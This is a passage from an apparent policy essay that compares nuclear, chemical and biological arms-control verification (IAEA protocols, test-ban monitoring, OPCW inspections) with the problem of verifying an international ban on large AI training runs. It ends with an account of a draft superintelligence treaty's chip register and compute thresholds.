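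In the early 2010s Russia and several other states objected that this method gave IAEA officials too much discretion. They feared that officials would treat similar countries differently, perhaps on the basis of foreign intelligence. India had warned about the abuse of intelligence as early as 1994. The IAEA has responded by standardising its procedure, including a model secret plant with fixed processing times, and maintains that it can distinguish between states without discriminating. Standard procedures make favouritism harder, but officials still have to judge a country's technical abilities and the reliability of their information. A fixed schedule for each kind of plant would be easier to defend as fair, but it would direct effort to plants that matter little and would not cover places missing from the schedule.

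### Which states joined and which refused

The protocol was in force for 144 states at the end of June 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146. Joining is voluntary, but the obligations are binding once the protocol is in force.

Brazil and Argentina are the best-known states with sizeable nuclear industries to have refused the protocol. They inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency, ABACC, alongside the IAEA, and regard this as sufficient. Brazil also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also refused, citing Israel's position outside the NPT. Algeria complained in 1996 that developing countries would "bear the brunt" of the new rules. It signed in 2018 but had not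 brought the protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

The five recognised nuclear powers also have protocols, but these differ significantly from the model (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021). China and Russia accepted only measures relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted all the measures but excluded activities of "direct national security significance", along with associated places and information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes To Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) still required American companies to report more than before. Rosenthal and colleagues think the model could not have won approval without some commitment from the nuclear powers. Other states disliked accepting burdens that those countries did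 not bear.

Iran shows how easily a state can withdraw its cooperation. It signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop again, according to a chronology by ABC 17 News.

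Iran's basic safeguards agreement remained in force, but it did not guarantee inspections either. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to the IAEA (2026). A second round of attacks began that month, and the agency carried out no verification under the agreement after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). The European Union maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

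In a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment, a former head of IAEA safeguards argued that in difficult cases inspectors sometimes need more authority than the protocol gives them to provide timely assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The Additional Protocol extended reporting to the things a hidden weapons programme would need, because the IAEA could not inspect a plant it did not know about. Inspectors of a training ban would have the same reason to ask for chip registers and export records. They could also separate reporting from inspection, as the protocol does, so that thousands of owners might declare their chips but inspectors would visit only a few.

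The protocol's short equipment list would be harder to copy for AI. Negotiators could leave out dual-use goods because a secret enrichment plant also needs specialised parts that have few other buyers. AI chips are much more like the dual-use goods, since they can run finished models as well as train new ones. A register could still exclude phones, laptops and most other electronics, but it would cover many companies that never train a large model. A low training threshold would add more owners, because if fifty chips are enough for a forbidden run, the register can exempt few of them.

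Uranium enrichment and AI training differ most in the evidence they leave behind. Enriched uranium leaves particles that are difficult to remove. In 2003 inspectors found such particles in a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, although Iran had delayed their access and renovated the building. A training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but the chips look the same afterwards. The main evidence left is the model and the computer's records. The operator can move the model elsewhere and delete or falsify the records.

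Inspections at a day's notice are less useful for detecting AI training than for detecting undeclared nuclear work. Cleaning every trace of uranium from a plant in 24 hours is very hard, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes. Inspectors could still use short-notice visits to count chips, because removing thousands of them in a day would be slow and conspicuous. But inspectors would need monitoring during the run, or records that the operator could not alter, to learn what the chips had been computing. Both require more continuous access to a data centre than complementary access gives to a nuclear site.

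The trade of wider reporting for fewer routine visits would also be hard to reproduce for AI. The IAEA can check used fuel less often because a state still has to reprocess it, which requires a plant and takes time. A data centre that runs AI models for users may need only different software to start training, provided its chips have fast enough connections. The largest sites could then cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP within days. In the IAEA's terms, every large data centre would be on a near-term route to a violation. Inspectors would therefore need to watch declared data centres almost as closely even if they were confident that a country had no secret ones.

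The NPT lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons, so exemptions from inspection in those countries don't undermine its ban on new nuclear states. A ban on large training runs, however, would need the full participation of both the United States and China. If either could exclude computing of national security significance from inspection, it could carry out a forbidden run in an excluded building, and the other would have little reason to trust the agreement.

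A treaty might excuse a small country from most requirements if all its AI chips together could not complete a forbidden training run within a reasonable time. Problems with the original small quantities protocol suggest that such countries should still report their chips and let inspectors check the total. The number of countries that qualified would depend on the threshold, and would shrink as more of them bought chips.

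## Nuclear test bans checked mostly from a distance

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors may visit mines, laboratories and factories because a hidden enrichment plant is hard to detect from abroad. A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect because it shakes the ground, sends low-frequency sound through air or water and may release radioactive gas, all of which instruments in other countries can record. Governments have therefore checked limits on nuclear tests mostly from outside the testing country, with few visits. But they have had to decide what to do about tests too small to identify from that distance.

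### The inspection dispute of 1963

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but the talks went on. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because seismographs could record them but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. According to *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in The Harvard Crimson, the United States held that a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. It wanted to send inspectors each year to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

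The United States at first insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year. By April 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three. A misunderstanding had made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested two to four inspections, while Dean maintained he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American records.

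*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on limits for AI, notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 tremors a year. Three inspections would cover about 4 percent of them and seven would cover 10 percent, so neither would be enough to rule out a secret test. But inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, and a state planning a series of tests would risk a visit after each one.

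The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions to stop inspectors from spying on their way to a site. Khrushchev wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious, though he recognised that it might occur at or near a sensitive military installation. Khrushchev also offered three unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Kennedy replied that they were outside the most earthquake-prone areas and would do little to help identify earthquakes there. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them.

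In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota of inspections covering several years, which each side could draw on more flexibly. Their joint letter, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), describes talks stalled because Moscow wanted to settle the number of inspections first, but the Western governments could not agree on a number until they knew what an inspector would be allowed to do.

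On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection, though he would still allow the black boxes. Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compared the assurance to a cat's promise to eat mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Escort rules could not reassure a government that expected inspectors to exploit any lapse.

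The negotiators turned to a ban that needed no inspections, covering tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They initialled the text ten days later. The US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October. Underground testing remained legal, and American officials had started preparing a series of larger underground tests in August.

Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would not stop the arms race but would reassure the public that nobody was still contaminating the atmosphere. That was a substantial benefit, and states could check for atmospheric tests without entering each other's territory. Harriman also hoped the ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because the Americans believed that no country could acquire them without testing in the atmosphere, but India's first test, in 1974, was underground.

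### Measuring explosions against a limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow, but his defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could readily monitor any of these limits, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification*, so the Americans probably chose the highest to protect their weapons programme.

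The limit did not apply until 1976, so until then both countries were free to test larger warheads for their next generation of missiles. They also needed a second treaty for explosions used in excavation and other civilian work, since either side could otherwise have presented an oversized weapons test as engineering. Both treaties allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

An explosion of 150 kilotons is easy to detect anywhere in the world, but its size is harder to measure. Seismologists used a formula of the form

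*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction,

where *M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the explosive yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants based on earlier tests. The correction is necessary because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet test sites does. Without it, Soviet tests look too large. In 1965 the Americans exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

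In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that Soviet measurements needed correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, lawful tests near the limit could look like violations, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet results were consistent with yields of 150 kilotons or less.

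The government described its seismic estimates as accurate within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, 95 percent of the measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a state that tested at 300 kilotons would have less than one chance in 40 of producing a measurement of 150 or below, and an equal chance of one above 600. It could not count on the error going its way. Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of seismic waves. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

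*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*).

Three methods with a factor of two each would give about 1.5.

The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the original accuracy good enough. They expected to detect any sustained programme of oversized tests, and thought that a single inaccurately measured test would bring little military advantage. President Reagan wanted more certainty and called for CORRTEX, an on-site method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast it shortens.

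This method requires access to the other country's test site and cannot detect a secret test, because somebody has to install the cable beforehand. Its advantage in accuracy was also doubtful. In 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Americans use it on a test in Nevada. It gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismic measurements of the same explosion gave 140 kilotons.

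The two governments began negotiating new verification rules in November 1987, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, according to FAS. The new protocol provided for both seismic and cable measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Verification had become much more intrusive, although the yield limit was still 150 kilotons.

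Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle to a complete ban was political, because several American administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about measurement to delay a ban. They clearly favour such a ban, but a former Pentagon official supported their account in 1988, saying that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX because it used up time. Some senators did express concern about measuring Soviet tests. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise demand more access than verifying it requires, even if its text were narrow.

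### A complete ban and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, however small. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty. It is not yet in force because all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified it but later withdrew.

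The monitoring network already operates. Its design calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* reports that 170 of the stations record vibrations in the ground and 60 record very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere. The other 91 record sound in the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has not signed the treaty.

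Every signatory can receive the data, so a country without its own satellites or seismic stations abroad does not have to trust another government's intelligence. The CTBTO spends about $130 million a year and has nearly 300 staff. The number of stations does not depend on how many laboratories or companies do lawful nuclear work, whereas an AI chip register grows with the number of chip owners.

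However, the treaty also bans explosions too small for the network to identify. In February 2026, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). The United States had just accused China of conducting a test in June 2020, an accusation China called groundless. Floyd first replied that the stations had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, by the Japanese research institute JIIA (2026). Eleven days later he added that they had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish the cause. An outside expert told NPR that nobody could confirm or deny a test (Connecticut Public, 2026).

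On-site inspections are meant to settle such cases, but states cannot request one until the treaty enters into force. Under the treaty text, reprinted in CTBTO (2023), at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council must approve an inspection, which can last 60 days and be extended by up to 70 more. The inspectors must stay within one continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, according to an official analysis on the FAS website. This area, equal in size to a square about 32 kilometres on each side, surrounds the site of the suspicious event.

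An inspection of this kind would be rare but very large. For a practice inspection in Namibia in October and November 2026, the CTBTO assembled about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The search area was about 900 square kilometres, and the exercise cost N$150 million, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

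Very small explosions also create pressure to inspect lawful work. Nuclear powers are still allowed to carry out "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Observers would visit permitted experiments to confirm that they were not forbidden ones, much as AI inspectors might have to visit data centres that only run finished models.

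### What an AI ban of this kind would cover

Large data centres are visible from outside, though small ones are harder to find. A seismic station can detect a banned nuclear test itself, but a satellite image of a data centre shows only a building, which may be used for something entirely legal. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of their peak speed can perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in a year. An observer who knows only the site's size cannot tell whether all of those operations went into one training run or none did. This uncertainty is far greater than the factor of two that troubled the US Senate.

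States could avoid this problem by limiting something they can see, such as the number of chips or the power supply at one site. Satellites could do much of the checking, and inspectors would have less need to know what the chips were computing. But the treaty would also forbid large data centres used only to answer users' questions. Like Coe and Vaynman's ban on all motor vehicles, it would need less surveillance because it would ban more.

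If states wanted to keep those data centres, they could ban only what they could check, as they did in 1963. They might set the training threshold so high that only a few enormous sites could cross it. Inspectors would still have to enter those sites or monitor their chips, but could leave everyone else alone. Developers could still train smaller models, and some would probably work harder to get better results from permitted runs. Similarly, weapons designers working under the 150-kiloton limit got better at using smaller tests to predict how large warheads would perform, which made the forbidden tests less important.

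How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. A treaty meant to slow an arms race can work despite an occasional violation if a single forbidden run brings only a small advantage, as Nixon and Ford assumed about a single oversized test. If the parties fear that one run could produce a system nobody can control, they need a much better chance of detecting the first violation, preferably before the run finishes.

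Verifying a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be more like verifying the complete test ban than the treaty of 1963. The roughly fifty chips needed to cross the threshold would fit in an ordinary building, where satellites are unlikely to detect them, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records or reports from people who know about the project.

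## Chemical weapons inspections in civilian industry

A satellite photograph can show a chemical plant, but not whether it makes pesticide or nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, therefore allows foreign inspectors into ordinary factories. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of the plants they visit belong to private companies that have never made a weapon, so the convention is a closer precedent for inspecting data centres than nuclear safeguards are.

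### Which plants must report

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which plants must report. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, is an ingredient in some inks but also a starting material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that armies have used but industry needs in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

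Most of the plants that have to report make no chemicals on these lists. They make other organic chemicals in large quantities, and they have to report because their equipment is versatile enough to make toxic ones. The table combines inspection rules from the UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), with 2024 figures from the OPCW (2025).

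| What the plant makes or uses | Annual quantity that makes it inspectable | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 | Minimum notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Any declared production | 28 | 11 | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
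| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies in the last group report only the site's name, owner and address, the types of product it makes, the number of plants and a rough range for total output. They do not describe their manufacturing processes. A Schedule 2 plant reports how much of each listed chemical it produced, processed or consumed, and inspectors may check three years of its records instead of one.

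By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were large enough for inspection. By comparison, 14 countries have declared 97 plants that once made chemical weapons, about one for every 57 declared civilian sites.

Exporting and importing countries both declare their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. In 2023, the figures did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical errors, but they would make it harder to notice a diverted shipment. A register of AI chips should be more accurate, because inspectors can count chips individually and identify them by serial number.

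### What happens during an inspection

The OPCW chooses sites with an algorithm based on the risk a plant poses and when inspectors last visited. The OPCW then notifies the government, which telephones the company. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. In Britain, officials meet them at the airport and check their passports and equipment against an approved list, then escort them throughout the visit.

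A manager first explains what the site does. The inspectors then look at production lines, control rooms, warehouses and waste treatment. They may also want to see the first-aid room, and the British guide advises firms to expect questions about the medicines kept there and about special ventilation in laboratories. Afterwards they compare the company's declaration with its invoices, stock records and production logs. For listed chemicals, they calculate whether the amounts brought in or made at the site match the amounts that left, were used up or remain in store. At plants making only unlisted chemicals, they check total output. Under treaty rules reproduced by FAS, they see records at these plants only if both sides agree that this would help.

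Only six of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024 included sampling, and none did in 2021 or 2022. Plant staff collect the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors normally analyse it at the site or nearby to see whether it contains any listed chemicals.

Under managed access, which nuclear inspectors later adopted, the company can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random and open only that one. The company must still show it is complying, and the guide warns that routine use of these measures will arouse suspicion. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking documents without permission.

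In 2024 no industrial inspection ended in an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for cases where inspectors could not rule out a prohibited activity. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. At three sites they found that the plant should not have been on the inspection list.

This record does not prove that industry is free of weapons work, because inspectors visit so few sites. A plant in the largest group has about a 3 percent chance of a visit in a given year, which would come to 27 percent over ten years if the OPCW chose plants purely at random. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes the inspection method as closer to risk assessment and spot checks than to the strict accounting of nuclear safeguards. He was a technical adviser during the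 treaty's negotiation and later worked for the OPCW.

Spot checks also take little staff time. The industrial inspections of 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, roughly the working year of ten people. Even so, the OPCW has struggled to maintain them. It carried out 241 a year before the pandemic, and members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to a budget decision (OPCW, 2025). But *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

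### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

Routine visits go only to declared plants. To deal with hidden ones, the convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, on 12 hours' notice. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The host has no right to refuse, although it can use managed access and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. Only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, can stop the inspection.

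No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, where there was good reason to. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW and the United Nations eliminated the stockpile Syria declared, but reports of new attacks followed in 2014, and inspectors found gaps in the declaration. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, adding a weapons plant and four research sites.

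The government fell that December, and inspectors gained much better access. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme, and that its staff visited 20 of them in the year from March 2025. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

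Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when the Syrian attacks resumed, said in a speech that members should normally have used the challenge procedure but none was willing to (Uzumcu (2024)). Trapp suggests that governments thought the political risk was too high, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would lose credibility and the suspect could claim to have been cleared.

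Governments also had less confrontational options. With Syria's consent, the OPCW's director-general set up two investigative teams, one to examine alleged attacks and the other to examine Syria's declaration. But members had never negotiated rules for these teams, so the teams' work depended on Syrian cooperation, and Syria and Russia could dispute their methods.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some countries from cheating, which would be a more favourable explanation for why these inspections go unused. It did not deter Syria, which hid weapons for more than a decade.

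The political explanation seems strongest, because members also did not use an easier procedure. In 2013 the Executive Council told inspectors to visit any site in Syria that a member linked to the weapons programme, unless the director-general thought a visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council gave itself no power to block these visits, yet no member named a site. In the convention's early years, the United States also repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection.

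The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that only member states can start an investigation, so the OPCW's staff cannot act when states do not. An AI treaty with the same rule would probably have the same problem. It might work better if inspectors could routinely choose some undeclared sites themselves, so that a visit would not amount to one government accusing another.

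### How the United States made inspections lawful

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a government safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refused. The inspector could get a warrant by showing that the agency had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan, even without evidence that the business had broken the law.

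The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also distinguishes between routine and challenge inspections. Officials first ask for the company's consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, they can ask a judge for an administrative warrant and explain how the OPCW selected the site. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, for which officials must show probable cause, meaning specific grounds to expect evidence of a violation. That could be difficult if the accusing government wanted to keep its intelligence secret. The convention partly allows for this by letting a host state consider its constitutional limits on searches when it decides how much access to give.

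The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the convention in April 1997. One required these warrants, and another prohibited sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The 1998 law repeated the ban on exporting samples and allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. That power is hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and other governments could claim the same exception. The law offered companies some reassurance by making the US government liable if an inspector took their trade secrets.

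All this took time, and the US government was still seeking comments on its detailed rules for companies two years after ratification, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). Trapp lists the late US declaration of industrial sites among the early failures to comply with the convention.

American search law would therefore not prevent an AI treaty from sending inspectors to many private data centres. In one respect it makes broad inspection easier than targeted inspection, because a judge can approve a visit to a company that nobody suspects if the selection is neutral, but needs evidence to approve a search based on suspicion.

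### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added them. Under the final draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, laboratories handling the most dangerous organisms, and some vaccine and other production plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites, but the host government would have decided how much they could see. Members could also have requested investigations of suspected violations.

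The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States held that even the minimum useful monitoring was more than it could tolerate.

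There were good technical reasons to doubt that inspections could detect biological weapons production. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A small culture can become a large one within days, so a violator does not need a stockpile. Staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Even finding a dangerous organism may prove little, because lawful laboratories keep the same organisms for research.

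Trade secrets were also harder to protect in a drug plant than in a chemical plant. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector who takes a sample may take the strain with it. American drug companies opposed random visits, while American chemical manufacturers had helped design the chemical inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve them. The chemical manufacturers also had a commercial reason to support the chemical treaty, because it restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that stay out.

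Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, answered that inspections did not have to catch every violation, because declarations and the chance of a visit would make a large weapons programme harder to disguise as ordinary research. The United States had accepted much the same reasoning for chemical plants, most of which can expect a visit only once in several decades. Some critics suspected that the United States mainly wanted to protect its own secrets. In September 2001 journalists revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb.

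Thousands of chemical companies have tolerated reporting and occasional inspections for almost three decades. Broad verification can be acceptable if each company reveals little and inspectors are looking for something unrelated to its secrets. In biology, the sample that might expose a violation could also be the company's most valuable property. AI resembles both cases. Occasional visits to count chips could help keep a chip register accurate without exposing much, but the code and records that would show whether a training run broke the rules are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

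Spot checks would also be unlikely to catch a forbidden training run in progress. If inspectors visited 3 percent of data centres a year, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of visiting a particular site during a three-month run.

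## A draft superintelligence treaty and its register of AI chips

The most detailed published draft of a training ban would put AI data centres under continuous monitoring instead of relying on spot checks. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, released it in November 2025. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. They want to halt its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

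The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus. An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would organise the inspections. The authors accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and describe its numbers as best guesses. The draft still gives a concrete idea of how far verification might spread, because a treaty has to specify which chips inspectors count and which they can ignore.

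### Banned runs and licensed runs

The treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Countries could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not train them further in runs above 10^23 FLOP.

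Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The government would report each one in advance and give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. They could not take data away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

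If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, 10^22 costs roughly $10,000. A university group training a model on that budget would need the approval of two governments, at least one of them foreign. The treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model outside its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it allows members to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

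This licensing does little to show that nobody has exceeded 10^24 FLOP. To check that, inspectors need to know the size of a run, but they don't need to read the training data. The extra access serves two other purposes. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors might find new methods in the code. The access would also help the technical body learn how capable models of a given size are becoming. So small developers bear this burden mainly because the treaty is meant to control more than the largest runs.

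### The largest group of chips inspectors can ignore

To verify the ban itself, inspectors have to decide how small a group of chips must be before they can leave it alone. Let *T* be the training threshold in FLOP, *r* the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, *u* the share of that speed a training run achieves, and *t* the longest time a violator could keep the run going. The largest group that can go unwatched is then

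*N* = *T* / (*r* × *u* × *t*).

Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of an H100's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, so each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, one chip does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A one-year run therefore needs about 32 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 50 at a third of peak speed. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, a one-year run at half of peak speed would need about 32,000 chips to reach it.

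The treaty sets the limit for unmonitored groups of chips at 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where licensing begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Anyone with such a group could therefore carry out an unlicensed run in little more than a week. MIRI concedes this but relies on the two-year figure, because a forbidden run that long would be impractical and MIRI thinks somebody might notice it. Ruling out forbidden runs of up to three years would require lowering the limit to ten chips.

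The formula also assumes that separate groups cannot work together. A country could lawfully contain 2,000 unmonitored groups of 16 chips, or 32,000 chips. The treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to share a job, or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It also limits a group's total memory to that of 16 H100s, because extra memory could help a violator spread training over many sites. The limit is low partly to make such splitting difficult. But inspectors who never visit these groups would struggle to discover that somebody had linked them.

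### What each chip measure adds

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster above the limit and put it in a declared site. This is meant to close the gap that Iraq exploited. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they were. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into shared, monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The authors suggest that the American government could use its constitutional powers to take property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

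Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab. The limit could also cover groups of less powerful machines, because the treaty counts graphics processors as AI chips and measures a group by its combined capacity. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On a literal reading, an animation studio with 160 powerful workstations in one building might have to declare them. The draft leaves a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex, which could exclude such cases.

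Every 90 days, each country would send the technical body an updated register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Inspectors could compare successive registers with what they find on site and ask about missing chips. Owners could not explain a missing chip by saying it broke, because the treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

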